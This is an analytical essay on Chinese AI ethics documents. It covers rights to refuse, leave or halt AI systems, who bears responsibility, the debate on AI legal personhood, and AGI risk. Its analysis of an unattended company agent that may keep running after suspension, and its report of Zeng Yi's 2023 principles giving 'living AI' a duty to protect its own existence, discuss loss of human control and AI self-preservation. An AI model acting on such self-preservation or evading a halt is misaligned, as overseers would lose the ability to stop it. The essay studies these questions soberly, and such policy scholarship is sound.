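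If 人类 means every human being, the rights to decline a service and to end a conversation make sense, but the right to halt a system does not. It would let any passenger stop the software that runs a city's metro signals, and let a bank's competitors switch off its fraud filter.

If "human" means humanity as a whole, acting through governments or other institutions, halting an AI system becomes a public power, which fits the human control clause. But humanity as a whole does not take part in particular interactions, so no one would hold the right to leave them.

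The whole sentence is best read as contrasting humans with machines, so that whoever decides, refuses, leaves or halts must be a human and not an AI system. The committee used 人类 the same way in Article 3(5), where humans are the ultimate responsible entity (最终责任主体) for what AI does. The committee placed humans above machines but did not specify which humans may do what. Such a sentence could have been written either by someone worried about runaway AI or by someone who merely thought that companies should not let software make decisions that belong to people.

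Both interpretations appear in 2021 news coverage. Shen presented the norms mainly as protection for users, in line with the government's campaign to rein in large technology companies. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, told Shen that the Chinese state was thinking seriously about long-term changes "from social alienation to existential risks". She was describing China's approach to AI as a whole, and none of the 25 articles mentions existential risk. Her comment is a well-informed outsider's view of what lay behind the norms, which is weaker evidence than an account from the drafters.

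### Duties on suppliers and users

The specific norms in the later chapters show how the committee expected people to use these rights. Articles 16 and 17 apply to those who make, run or sell AI products, and Article 19 to those who buy, consume or operate them.

Article 16 supports users' ability to refuse AI or stop using it. Suppliers should tell users clearly that a product uses AI, label what the AI can and cannot do, and protect users' rights to know and to consent. They should also offer a simple, easily understood way to choose or leave "AI mode" (人工智能模式). This works well when a product has another mode, such as a customer service line with human staff, but the committee did not require companies to keep one. It mentions alternatives only in Article 3(2), for vulnerable and special groups, and only "as needed". Article 16 also bans obstacles to equal access to AI. A supplier that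 makes its AI mode tedious to leave breaks the rule on simplicity but not this ban.

Article 19 covers the opposite case, in which one person's use of AI affects somebody else. Users should respect the right of the parties concerned not to use AI products or services. This is the only one of the 18 specific norms that describes not using AI as a right (权利), and it applies to organisations as well as individuals. An employer that buys an AI interview system is therefore a user, and a job applicant could reasonably claim to be a party concerned.

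The power to halt an AI system has much less support in the later articles. The verb 中止 (halt) does not appear after Article 3(4). Under Article 17, the closest provision, suppliers should prepare emergency procedures and plans for compensating losses, monitor their systems, respond to user feedback and guard against systemic failures. They should also be ready at all times to help the parties concerned intervene (干预) in a system, "in accordance with laws and regulations" (依法依规), to reduce losses and avoid risks.

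A right to halt a system at any time has become a supplier's duty to assist when someone has legal grounds to intervene. The parties concerned could be regulators, corporate customers or injured users, and the committee did not rank them. The references to compensation and systemic failure suggest that the emergency it had in mind was a product breaking down and costing people money.

The research and supply norms do not require a stop button. Article 12 requires developers to improve their systems gradually, but the improvements need not include a reliable way to suspend a system. Under Article 22, users should learn the skills they need for operation, maintenance and emergencies, which makes them partly responsible for stopping a faulty system.

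The 2019 texts contain less about leaving or stopping an AI system. Under "Informed-consent", the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* state that people affected by a system should be able to give sufficiently informed consent to its impact on their rights and interests. Developers and operators should also establish "reasonable data and service revocation mechanisms" for unexpected circumstances. The *Principles* thus present leaving as a remedy after something has gone wrong, and one that need only be reasonable, rather than as something people may do whenever they like. They do not mention stopping the system itself.

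In New America's translation, the privacy principle of the Governance Principles includes the rights to know and to choose, and a way to revoke permission to use personal data. Revoking permission stops the use of one's own data, whereas Article 3(4) of the Ethical Norms also covers the system that processes it. Of the four texts, only the Joint Pledge had provided in 2019 for humans to take over a running system.

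### Automated decisions in EU and Chinese law

Part of Article 3(4) closely resembles Chinese privacy law, which the drafters evidently consulted. The legislature adopted the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021, five weeks before the Ethical Norms, and China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021) gives 1 November as the date it took effect. Article 5 of the law's official Chinese text requires companies to process personal information according to 合法、正当、必要和诚信原则, the principles of legality, propriety, necessity and good faith. The committee used exactly these words in Article 3(3) of the Ethical Norms. Article 11 of the Ethical Norms also lists seven of the eight stages of data handling from Article 4 of the law, in the same order, omitting only deletion.

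Article 24 of the law covers automated decisions. Companies that use personal information to make them must keep the process transparent and the results fair, and may not charge people unreasonably different prices. Personalised marketing must come with a non-personalised option or an easy way to refuse it. If an automated decision may significantly affect someone's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. Under Article 44, as translated in Prighter's *Individuals' Rights in Personal Information Processing Activities*, individuals may also decide on, restrict or refuse the processing of their information.

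The European model for such rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The commentary site GDPR-Text describes this as a general ban with exceptions. Companies may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

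Wang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, points out that Article 24 has none of the European exceptions, which may place a heavy burden on Chinese companies. It also lacks the European safeguards, giving the individual no right to human intervention, to be heard or to contest the result. The legislature did not define a "significant" effect or specify how detailed an explanation must be. The burden also depends on whether anyone objects, because Article 24 as worded allows a Chinese lender to let software decide until a customer refuses, while a European lender needs one of the exceptions from the start.

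Chinese scholars still disagree about how the right should work. *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用*, an article on automated decisions by government offices, criticises the provision as relatively crude and inflexible. It argues for a middle course between treating the provision as a ban and treating it as an ordinary individual right, and connects the provision with "human in the loop" (人在回路) governance, in which people take part in the machine's decisions.

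Article 3(4) is broader than either law but weaker. It applies to any AI service, whether or not the service uses personal data or makes an important decision. But nobody can enforce it, and it gives people no right to an explanation or to have a human reconsider a decision. If a person refuses an AI service under Article 3(4), no one has to provide a human decision in its place.

Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 24 of the Chinese law gives individuals a right to halt a system. For that, the better comparison is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 2019, a non-binding text by an expert group that the EU had set up. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), the Commission reported that the group published a first draft in December 2018 and delivered a revised version in March 2019, two months before the Beijing Principles. The first of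 the group's seven requirements is "human agency and oversight". Agency includes the protection from solely automated decisions in the GDPR, while oversight is about supervising the system. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online explanation of the requirement, lists three forms of supervision:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision the system makes.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** a person can intervene during design and monitors the system while it runs.
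- **Human-in-command:** a person oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it.

cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, an analysis by a German think tank, adds that people should be able to override AI decisions and to decide not to use AI in specific situations. This is close to Article 3(4), which also puts personal choice and control of the system under one heading. The Chinese committee may have borrowed from the Europeans, but the ideas were common by 2021 and the similarity proves nothing about who read whom.

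The two documents differ mainly in degree. The expert group accepted that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and expected stricter testing and governance where people could oversee less. Its checklist for developers included a question about a stop button and whether it aborts the whole process, aborts part of it, or hands control to a human. The Chinese committee wrote that AI must *always* be under human control, without distinguishing risky systems from harmless ones or explaining what control consists of.

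Chinese regulators have since returned to the narrower subject of automated decision-making. TC260 published guidelines on AI ethics and safety on 19 May 2026 that address it among other topics and serve as a principles-based reference. *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), from SESEC, a European standards project in China, covers these guidelines.

### A credit-scoring app

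Suppose a woman applies for a small loan through an app. Wang describes how lenders train models that predict creditworthiness by weighting data such as online purchases and social network activity. The woman buys little online, so the lender's model has little data on people like her and underrates her creditworthiness. The app rejects her within seconds.

A loan applicant could refuse to be scored by AI. Article 16 entitles her to know that AI is involved and to leave AI mode, and under Article 19 a lender that buys its scores from another company should respect her right not to use AI. But if the lender has no loan officers, leaving AI mode means going without the loan. The lender might also argue that she is not using AI, since it uses the model and she is only being scored. The committee did not settle whether someone in her position accepts an "AI-provided service".

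The privacy law helps her more. She can ask for an explanation and object to a fully automated refusal. The law also bars a company from withholding a service because she will not consent to the use of her data, unless the company needs the data to provide the service. A lender would claim that it does. In the EU she would have a stronger case. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision covered by its rule on automated decisions, and if the lender relied on the contract exception, she could still ask for a human to review the refusal. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the AI Act, will also require the lender to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using AI to evaluate creditworthiness.

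She can close the app at any time, but this achieves little because the score already exists and Article 3(4) does not cover what happens to it afterwards. She can also withdraw her consent under Article 15 of the privacy law, but this does not invalidate what the company has already done with her data.

A user of the lending app cannot suspend its model, because that would stop lending to everyone else who uses the app. The lender's risk managers can suspend the model, and the supplier should help them under Article 17. A regulator can also act, but under the privacy law rather than the Ethical Norms. Wang lists suspension of business among that law's penalties, along with fines of up to 50 million yuan or five per cent of the previous year's turnover. Under Article 13, developers should avoid bias, and Article 20 forbids the use of AI that does not comply with laws, ethics or standards.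 If the user proved that the model was biased, the lender should therefore stop using it, but the Ethical Norms give her no way to make the lender stop.

A lender's model that rejects an applicant may still satisfy the human control clause even if no staff member saw her application, because staff chose the model, set the score below which it rejects people, and can change both. If the clause required "meaningful" human control, compliance would depend on whether staff understand why the model rejects people like her.

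### An AI agent on a company's servers

Suppose a company installs an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself. The agent updates software and moves files on the company's servers overnight, and no employee watches it.

The company can refuse the agent when deciding whether to buy it, since buying and operating AI both count as use under Article 2. Its customers have no obvious opportunity to refuse it, even though their records are on the servers. Article 16 gives users information and a way to exit, but the customers are not users of the agent and may never learn that it exists. The privacy law protects their data, but its rule on automated decisions does not apply to an agent that only moves files. As Wang explains, that rule covers programs that evaluate a person's behaviour, habits, or economic, health or credit status and then make a decision. Article 22 of the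 GDPR would not apply either, because the agent makes no decision about any individual.

The right to leave is useless when an agent is working overnight and no one is interacting with it. If an employee gave the agent its instructions and then logged off, that employee has already left, and the agent keeps working. The committee wrote the right for systems like chatbots, where ending the conversation usually ends the activity as well.

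Halting is therefore the only right in Article 3(4) that matters once the agent is running, and it has the least support in the later chapters. The company's administrators can suspend the agent if they notice a problem. Under Article 22 they should have learned how, and under Article 17 the supplier should monitor the system and help. But the committee did not require an alarm to alert them, or specify how quickly a suspension must work or whether it must cover other programs the agent has started and tasks it has left running on another company's machines.

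People may also disagree about whether to stop the agent. An administrator may want to halt it while a manager wants it to finish. Another company may want it stopped at once because it is overloading that company's servers. Each has a claim under the wording of Article 3(4) because all of them are human, so a rule that puts humans before machines cannot resolve the disagreement. Ordinary law and the company's own chain of command would have to resolve it.

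The requirement that AI "always" be under human control more plausibly means that someone *could* step in than that someone is watching. On this reading, an unattended agent complies as long as its off switch works, so compliance depends on how the agent is engineered. If the clause required someone to be watching, it would forbid unattended agents, along with spam filters and much of the other automation that was common in 2021, which the committee cannot have intended.

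The Ethical Norms are addressed to people and institutions, and the right to halt an AI system does not ensure that the system will stop. If a company's AI agent keeps running after an administrator suspends it, the company no longer meets Article 3(4). Article 17 requires the supplier to help, but the Ethical Norms do not specify what anyone should do if that help fails.

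## Human responsibility and whether AI is treated as a tool

None of the three documents calls AI a tool (工具), but all three describe it as something that people make and use for human purposes. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* state, under "For Humanity", that research and development should "serve humanity" and conform to human values. Principle I of the Governance Principles states that AI development should serve the progress of human civilisation (服务人类文明进步). The strongest wording is in Article 3(5) of the Ethical Norms, which makes humans the ultimate responsible entity (最终责任主体).

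Serving humanity does not by itself make something a tool, since doctors and civil servants also serve. Both 2019 texts call for the development of AI, rather than AI itself, to serve humanity, and development is a human activity. The phrase about serving humanity does not appear in the 2021 Ethical Norms, where Article 3(1) instead asks for people-centred (以人为本) AI activities that put the public interest first. The idea that machines rank below people therefore rests mainly on the human control clause and Article 3(5) there.

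### How Article 3(5) denies AI the standing of a subject

CSET translates the heading of Article 3(5) as "Strengthening of Accountability". After the phrase about humans, the committee asked for clear responsibilities for everyone with a stake in AI, self-discipline at every stage of a system's life, and an accountability mechanism. It also said that people should not avoid investigations or evade their responsibility.

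The important word, 主体, means a subject in Chinese law and philosophy, as opposed to an object (客体). A legal subject can hold rights and owe duties, while an object is something that others have rights over. CSET's "entities" is a fair translation of the everyday administrative sense, "party", but it obscures the connection with the question of whether AI could be a legal subject (法律主体). The committee also used 主体 in several other articles, such as Article 7 on officials' power and Article 14 on intellectual property, each time evidently to mean people or organisations.

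Article 3(5) requires that responsibility end with a human. If a warehouse robot injures a worker, the injury therefore cannot be treated as the robot's own act, for which the robot must pay from its own property or be punished. Since nobody could enforce duties against the robot, it has none in any practical sense. Without duties it cannot be a full legal subject, so it must be an object, and most people call an object built for a purpose a tool.

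The later steps of this argument are weaker than the first. An infant cannot be held responsible for the damage it causes, yet it can own property and has rights that a court will protect. A legislature could likewise protect an AI system while leaving all responsibility with people. "Ultimate" (最终) also does not mean "sole", so a system could pay compensation from an insurance fund as long as people backed the fund. Article 3(5) prevents an AI system from taking the blame and makes a fuller legal status unlikely, but does not exclude it.

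The rest of the article suggests that the committee was concerned about people evading responsibility, such as a company manager who says that the algorithm made the decision. The rules against evading responsibility and avoiding investigations would do little to stop a machine from claiming rights or escaping control.

### Which human answers

The Governance Committee did not specify which human is responsible. Under principle VI of its 2019 text, the accountability mechanism should clarify the responsibilities of developers, users and 受用者, the people who receive or benefit from AI. In 2021 the committee replaced this list with "stakeholders" (利益相关者). The specific norms in the 2021 text give each group some duties. Developers should review their own work and refrain from unethical research (Article 10). Users should avoid harming others even unintentionally (Article 19) and report security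 flaws and gaps in the rules (Article 21). The committee did not rank these duties, so they do not establish who is responsible first when several people have each done something wrong.

A fatal accident involving a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018 shows the difficulty. According to *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*, a paper on the state of AI ethics by Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu (2021), the sensors had not failed, but Uber had designed the system to ignore obstacles it classified as objects such as leaves or plastic bags, because braking for them would make passengers uncomfortable. Under Article 3(5), the company could not have blamed the car, but the article would not have helped to divide the blame among the engineers, the managers who approved the design and the test driver.

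Zeng Yi raised a harder case in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020), a set of slides on the German Ethics Council's website. An algorithm sets the working times of food delivery riders. If some riders can deliver faster, the system requires all of them to, and it fines those who do not. Riders then break traffic rules to keep up, and some may die. The riders broke the rules, the company set the fines, the programmers chose what the algorithm should optimise, and the customers got their food sooner. Under the 2019 wording, even the customers, as recipients, would have had some responsibility, and Article 3(5) is satisfied whichever of these people is held responsible.

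It is also unclear what follows if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Blame normally requires that someone knew of a danger or should have known. A system that learns after its release may do something that its developers could not have predicted and its user could not have prevented. Under Chinese product law, a producer can already escape liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. The committee asserted that a human is always responsible, but its non-binding text could not create liability without fault.

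The Joint Pledge addressed part of this problem in 2019. Under Article 8, in New America's translation, companies should be able to identify the responsible party promptly after harm occurs, and should develop insurance within the existing legal framework to spread the social risks of AI. Insurance compensates the victim even where nobody is to blame. Article 17 of the Ethical Norms, which calls for suppliers to have compensation plans, may serve the same purpose. The committee's word for responsibility, 责任, covers both paying for harm and deserving blame for it, though the two are separate.

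### The debate on legal personhood, 2017 to 2021

The State Council's 2017 plan called on the government to clarify 人工智能法律主体, literally "AI legal subject", and the related rights, duties and responsibilities. The phrase can mean that the law should identify who is responsible in matters of AI, or that it should decide whether AI itself is a legal subject. Scholars who wanted to recognise AI systems as "electronic persons" (电子人) could rely on the second reading.

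Chinese legal writing on AI then grew rapidly. Liu Yanhong's (2019) polemic against the "anti-intellectual" turn in the field, *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, described explosive growth in criminal law research on AI from 2017 and suggested that the State Council's plan had encouraged it. Theories of AI's criminal responsibility were the most visible result. Liu thought many authors were combining AI with a branch of law at random and inventing false problems (假问题).

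Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen (2021), in *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, a study of China's need for ethical supervision of AI, also mentioned two foreign precedents, a 2016 proposal in the European Parliament for electronic persons and Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot in 2017. They wrote that the European proposal would put advanced robots on the same footing as natural persons. This overstates the proposal, since the Parliament's main idea was that such robots should compensate for the damage they cause.

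In *人工智能民事主体资格论*, Shi Guanbin (2019), a professor of civil law at Hainan University, made one of the more careful cases for AI personhood. Shi argued that it would not contradict the nature of legal capacity, lower the standing of humans or violate ethics. Because a robot would need property to pay its debts, Shi proposed compulsory insurance, modelled on a company's registered capital. Personhood would help settle who owns works that AI creates and who pays when a self-driving car hurts someone. But Shi saw no urgency while existing law was adequate, and thought the choice should depend on whether personhood served human interests better.

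Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, expected the law to change in stages. Sun regarded early AI as still a tool. A robot would need its own consciousness and the ability to express its will before it could have legal personality, though it might first acquire particular rights such as copyright. Robots with strong AI might eventually receive a fictional personality, which the law grants for practical reasons, as it does to companies. Yang Yanchao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued in a Japanese law journal that AI already differs from the "tool" of older legal theory because it learns and decides by itself.

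Opponents mostly relied on what AI lacks. Ye Liangfang, in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a fit subject of criminal responsibility?"), gave three reasons for answering no:

- **Cognition:** AI performs well in single fields but faces obstacles in working across them.
- **Consciousness:** AI cannot develop consciousness by itself and people cannot put it there, so AI has no free will.
- **Emotion:** AI feels neither the pleasure of crime nor the pain of punishment, so punishing it is pointless.

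The first reason is much weaker now, because general-purpose models work across many fields. The other two do not depend on how capable a system is. Feng and Li (2020), in *AI刑事责任主体否定论的法理与哲理证成*, also denied that AI could be criminally responsible, and linked the issue to the question of what a human is.

Zhang Zhaoxiang and colleagues, two of whom worked at the same institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as Zeng, gave the clearest argument for calling AI a tool. They used the philosopher James Moor's four kinds of ethical agent. The first kind has ethical effects, the second has safety built into it, and the third can apply ethical rules to a situation. Only the fourth, the full ethical agent, has free will like a person. In classical theory, they wrote, responsibility depends on free will, not on how human a machine's behaviour looks. They concluded that policy should deal with the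 first three kinds and classify AI "as a tool and not a subject" (工具而非主体). They revised their paper five weeks after the Ethical Norms appeared and cited the Norms, but this conclusion was their own, not the committee's.

The speech-technology company iFlytek took a similar view on practical grounds. In comments to the World Intellectual Property Organization, it opposed naming AI as an inventor because a person always operates the AI in the background and because AI cannot exercise an inventor's rights, such as the right to payment. The company acknowledged that a future strong AI might innovate and even operate other AI systems.

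Article 3(5) can be read as the committee's answer to the question in the 2017 plan, which the Ethical Norms are meant to implement. This reading is inferred from the article's wording and timing, because the committee did not explain it. The article matches the position of the opponents of personhood on responsibility, but it is compatible with Shi's proposal if people pay the insurance premiums. Shi and his opponents agreed that human interests come first, so their debate was about how the law should serve people.

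The committee was less cautious than the scholars in putting no time limit on Article 3(5). Sun, iFlytek, and Zhang and colleagues all limited the claim that AI is a tool to the present stage of the technology, and Liu Lu and colleagues wrote that smart devices did not yet qualify as legal subjects. The committee could revise the article under Article 25, but until it does, the article covers future systems as well as those of 2021.

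### Harmony and symbiosis

Some of the committee's wording fits less well with the view of AI as a mere tool. Under Principle I of the Governance Principles, AI development should promote 人机和谐, which New America translates as "human-machine harmony". The committee kept the phrase in Article 3(1) of the Ethical Norms and added 友好, "friendliness". People don't usually describe their relationship with a tool as harmonious, so the phrase seems to imply that machines are a second party whose relations with people can go well or badly.

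Chinese officials, however, use the same vocabulary for things that are not subjects, such as nature. "Harmony between humans and nature" is a standard phrase of Chinese environmental policy, and principle III of the Governance Principles uses 友好 ("friendly") in the expression "environmentally friendly". In principle I, the phrases on either side of "human-machine harmony" require AI to conform to human values and to serve human civilisation. Harmony here means that the machine fits in with people, and does not imply that the two are equal. The English version republished by the Chinese Academy of Sciences supports this reading, since it translates the heading "harmony and friendliness" as "Harmony and Human-friendly".

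BAAI's phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis" goes further, because symbiosis is a biological term for different organisms living together. It appears under the governance principle "Harmony and Cooperation", which calls for cooperation between disciplines, sectors and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race" and cope jointly with AI's impact. The cooperating parties there are people and institutions, and the Beijing Principles, read on their own, could be taken to mean symbiosis among them. They do not mention machines as partners.

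Zeng, the lead drafter, later gave "optimizing symbiosis" a wider meaning. In his 2020 slides he traced the phrase to the Confucian idea of harmony, which he extended from the family and the state to different countries and then to "Harmony between Human and AI". He also cited the Japanese idea of *wa* and the African philosophy of *ubuntu*. In an essay, Zeng (2021) suggested that such shared ideas could inspire a harmonious coexistence between people and AI. His explanation is good evidence of what he had in mind, but the institutions that endorsed the principles in May 2019 may have understood the phrase differently.

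### Zeng Yi on tools and living AI

Zeng has not treated "tool" as a permanent description of AI. His 2020 slides list three relationships that people may have with AI: as tools, as partners, and as competitors or enemies. But he thought existing machines processed information without understanding anything; the delivery algorithm, for example, did not know "what it means to kill people".

He developed this into a theory in the *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), drafted with Lu Enmeng and Sun Kang at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which he directs. The *Principles* classed nearly all current AI as inanimate "machine intelligence", a product of efforts to build "seemingly intelligent information processing tools". But AGI (AI that matches humans across most mental tasks) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans) would have life and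 could become members of a "symbiotic society". Under the principles, humans should respect their dignity and autonomy, and should not threaten their survival as groups for humanity's own benefit unless they posed an extreme existential risk. AGI and superintelligence should also take part in making the society's rules.

The 2023 principles also give living AI duties. It should avoid harming humans, obey the law, and protect its own existence unless it breaks the law and a legal decision goes against its survival. An AI that can lose its life for breaking the law is responsible for its own acts. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(5), which Zeng had also helped to write two years earlier. Humans keep a "creators' responsibility" to check and verify the beings they help to build, but this is narrower than final responsibility for everything those beings do.

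Zeng may have changed his mind, or he may have understood Article 3(5) as a rule for the machines of 2021. The second explanation fits his other work better, because he already imagined conscious machines in his 2020 slides. Either way, the committee's unqualified wording cannot be taken to represent the views of all its members. In later slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng wrote that aligning AI with human values is not enough and that human values must also be able to change.

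Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* (2025) reports a lecture that the academy hosted at Peking University. In it, Zeng repeated the three possible roles for AI and said that the outcome depends on how people choose to build it now. He called for AI to "be treated as a tool that benefits humanity and ecology" when he was discussing limits on its use, but he also said, of its wider role in connecting civilisations, that it should not be treated merely as a powerful tool. For Zeng, then, "tool" describes present machines and how people should treat them, but does not settle their future status.

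### Humanity's position in the Joint Pledge

The plainest statement of human primacy, the view that humans keep a higher standing than AI systems and authority over them, comes from an industry alliance. Under Article 1 of the Joint Pledge, AI developers should uphold human freedom and dignity, follow the principle of human-centredness, and "prevent artificial intelligence from weakening and replacing humanity's position". This wording implies that humanity has a position and that AI could take it away. The three sets of principles contain no comparable sentence, and the Governance Committee assigned responsibility to humans as though their position were secure.

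How people could lose this standing is less clear. "Weakening" and "replacing" suggest a gradual process, which could include people leaving more decisions to software. It could also include unemployment, since Article 13 of the pledge provides for retraining people whose jobs AI has replaced. Article 1 mentions neither jobs nor machines that act against human wishes, though concern about dignity could cover both. The pledge addresses loss of control over a system separately, in Article 5. The alliance was therefore concerned with both humanity's standing and the control of particular systems, and did not assume that protecting the first would ensure the second.

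### Whether a tool is always under control

Calling AI a tool describes its purpose and legal standing, but people control it only to the extent that they can make it do what they want. An aircraft is undisputedly an object, but Liu Lu and colleagues gave an example from 2019 in which a data error in the flight computer left the pilots unable to take back control, and the aircraft crashed. They probably meant the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Ethiopia in March of that year, after flight software repeatedly pushed its nose down because of a false sensor reading.

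The same paper blamed accidents with driver-assistance systems on exaggerated claims about what the systems could do and on drivers who gave up control. These drivers handed over control because they trusted the systems too much, and believing that the systems were only tools may have made that easier. The delivery algorithm Zeng discussed failed in a different way, because it did what its makers had built it to do. He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

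A person can also control something that is not a tool. Employers direct employees and prisons confine inmates, yet employees and inmates are legal subjects. Legal standing therefore does not determine whether something is under control.

Opponents of AI personhood often reasoned in the other direction, from human control to AI's legal status. Chen Simin and Cai Chang (2024), in *论人工智能民事主体资格之否定*, argued that AI cannot be a civil subject partly because humans control and determine it, so it lacks independence. iFlytek's argument that an operator always stands behind an AI system has the same form. Classifying AI as a tool does nothing to secure that control. If a system did escape its operators' control, this part of the case for the classification would fail, although arguments from free will would remain.

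Some Chinese writers object that this picture misidentifies the danger. Yuan Wei (2021), in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Artificial Intelligence: Ruling Humanity or Serving It?"), argued on Marxist grounds that AI's benefits and risks both come from how people apply it, which depends on the mode of production. Liu Fangxi (2025), in *自动社会机械大脑*, similarly criticised mistaking the social power that AI embodies for a non-human force. On this view, workers who take orders from software are really taking orders from its owners. That describes the delivery riders' case well but the aircraft case badly, since the airline gained nothing from the software's error and could not stop it.

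Recent Chinese work is moving away from treating AI as a tool, largely because AI systems increasingly act on their own. Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, described the change from tool to agent as a technological break. Luo Ao and Li Tao, in *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能*, called AI a "quasi-subject" but still wanted it to be safe, reliable and controllable. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (2024), an article on AI's legal status, proposed treating AI agents as persons of limited capacity, with guardians who answer for them. An AI would then be a subject, but humans could still be the ultimate responsible entity. Whether the guardians could also control the AI would depend on how well it responded to them.

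## What the documents say about AGI, superintelligence and future risks

Most Chinese authors who called AI a tool were describing the machines of their time. BAAI and the Governance Committee also had to decide what to write about machines that did not yet exist. BAAI named AGI and superintelligence in May 2019. The committee wrote of "increasingly advanced AI" in June 2019 and only of risks in general in September 2021, though its language on human control became stronger between those dates.

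The *Asilomar AI Principles* are a useful comparison. AI researchers and others drew up the 23 principles in 2017 at a California conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

| | Asilomar (2017) | Beijing Principles (May 2019) | Governance Principles (June 2019) | Ethical Norms (September 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI | superintelligence, self-improving systems | AGI, superintelligence | "increasingly advanced AI" | no mention |
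| Dangers | "catastrophic or existential risks" | "potential risks" | "potential future risks" | "potential risks", "ethical risks" |
| Competition | no cutting corners on safety; no arms race in autonomous weapons | no "malicious AI race"; no monopolies | no monopolies; "open and orderly competition" | no monopolies that disrupt the market |
| Human control | humans choose whether and how to delegate decisions | more controllable systems | controllable AI and systems | humans decide, refuse, leave and halt; AI always under human control |

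### "Long-term Planning" in the Beijing Principles

The last of the 15 principles in BAAI's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* encourages continuous research on the potential risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. It also recommends considering "strategic designs" so that AI will always benefit society and nature. The document does not define the three kinds of AI. Augmented intelligence usually means technology that extends a person's own abilities, so it is odd to group it with AGI and superintelligence, which might not need human involvement.

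The principle is a weak commitment. It does not specify what the risks are, who should study them or who should pay. It also sets no condition on building AGI, so a laboratory could pursue it as fast as it liked and still comply. It appears under governance, not under research and development, where the duties of scientists and engineers are listed. However, the preamble lists long-term planning beside research, development, use and governance as a field the principles cover. This suggests that the drafters considered the subject important, even though they gave it only one principle.

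Under "Harmony and Cooperation", the Beijing AI Principles also warn of a "malicious AI race" but do not specify whether the race is between companies, laboratories or states. The proposed remedy is global cooperation, so the warning probably covers states as well as firms. The word "malicious" implies that some competition is acceptable. The national expert committee did not repeat the warning, and the competition discussed in its 2019 and 2021 documents is market competition.

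### Comparison with the Asilomar principles

Five of the 23 Asilomar principles are under the heading "Longer-term Issues", and they are far more specific than BAAI's. Under these principles, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's future capabilities. They should plan for advanced AI, and for catastrophic or existential risks, with care and resources in proportion to their importance. Systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth must be subject to strict safety and control measures. Superintelligence should serve all of humanity "rather than one state or organization".

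BAAI's Beijing AI Principles address the same subject and share the general aim that advanced AI should be good for everyone. They leave out existential risk, self-improvement and the restriction on who should benefit from superintelligence. An earlier Asilomar principle, on avoiding races, is also more precise than the Beijing warning about races. It calls on teams that develop AI to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards.

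Chinese specialists knew the Asilomar principles well before 2021. In a 2018 white paper on AI security, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, traced public concern about AI from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in 1942 to a 2017 event involving Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, almost certainly the publication of the Asilomar principles. New America translated excerpts from the white paper in February 2019. The drafters of the Beijing Principles very probably knew the Asilomar principles too, although their text does not cite them.

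Chinese readers may have read a somewhat different document, however, because the translator of the bilingual version on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website changed the meaning of several principles. The first English principle rejects "undirected intelligence", which the translator rendered as intelligence that is not under (human) control. Another principle warns against strong assumptions about AI's upper limits, meaning that people shouldn't be too sure AI has a low ceiling. In the Chinese it became a warning against "overly high" (过高) assumptions, which sounds like a caution against hype. Both changes are in line with the Ethical Norms, in which the committee put more emphasis on control and warned against exaggeration, but there is no evidence that the committee used this translation.

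### "Increasingly advanced AI" in principle VIII

The Governance Committee addressed future AI at the end of principle VIII, on agile governance, which is mostly about adapting rules as the technology changes and applying them throughout the life of a product. In New America's translation, the last sentence calls for people to "continue to research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" and to make sure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits society. The Chinese phrase is 未来更高级人工智能, "future, more advanced AI", so "future" describes the AI as well as the risks.

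The committee's sentence closely resembles BAAI's. Both begin with research on potential risks and end with AI that always benefits society. The committee may have shortened BAAI's version, since Zeng Yi helped write both, or both may come from an earlier draft. The committee's version also includes anticipating risks, which goes slightly further than encouraging research on them. It does not mention AGI, superintelligence or augmented intelligence.

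The new wording is broader but vaguer. "More advanced" could mean anything from a better facial-recognition system to a superintelligence, so the phrase needs no revision to cover the large language models that appeared after 2019, or whatever comes next. But it doesn't help officials identify which systems should worry them. The committee's text also doesn't mention that some scientists expected machines to surpass people.

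The two texts are 23 days apart, too short a time for Chinese opinion on AGI to have changed much, so the difference between them has more to do with who wrote them than when. Only the difference between the committee's 2019 and 2021 texts can reflect a change over time.

### Articles 8 and 3(6) of the Ethical Norms

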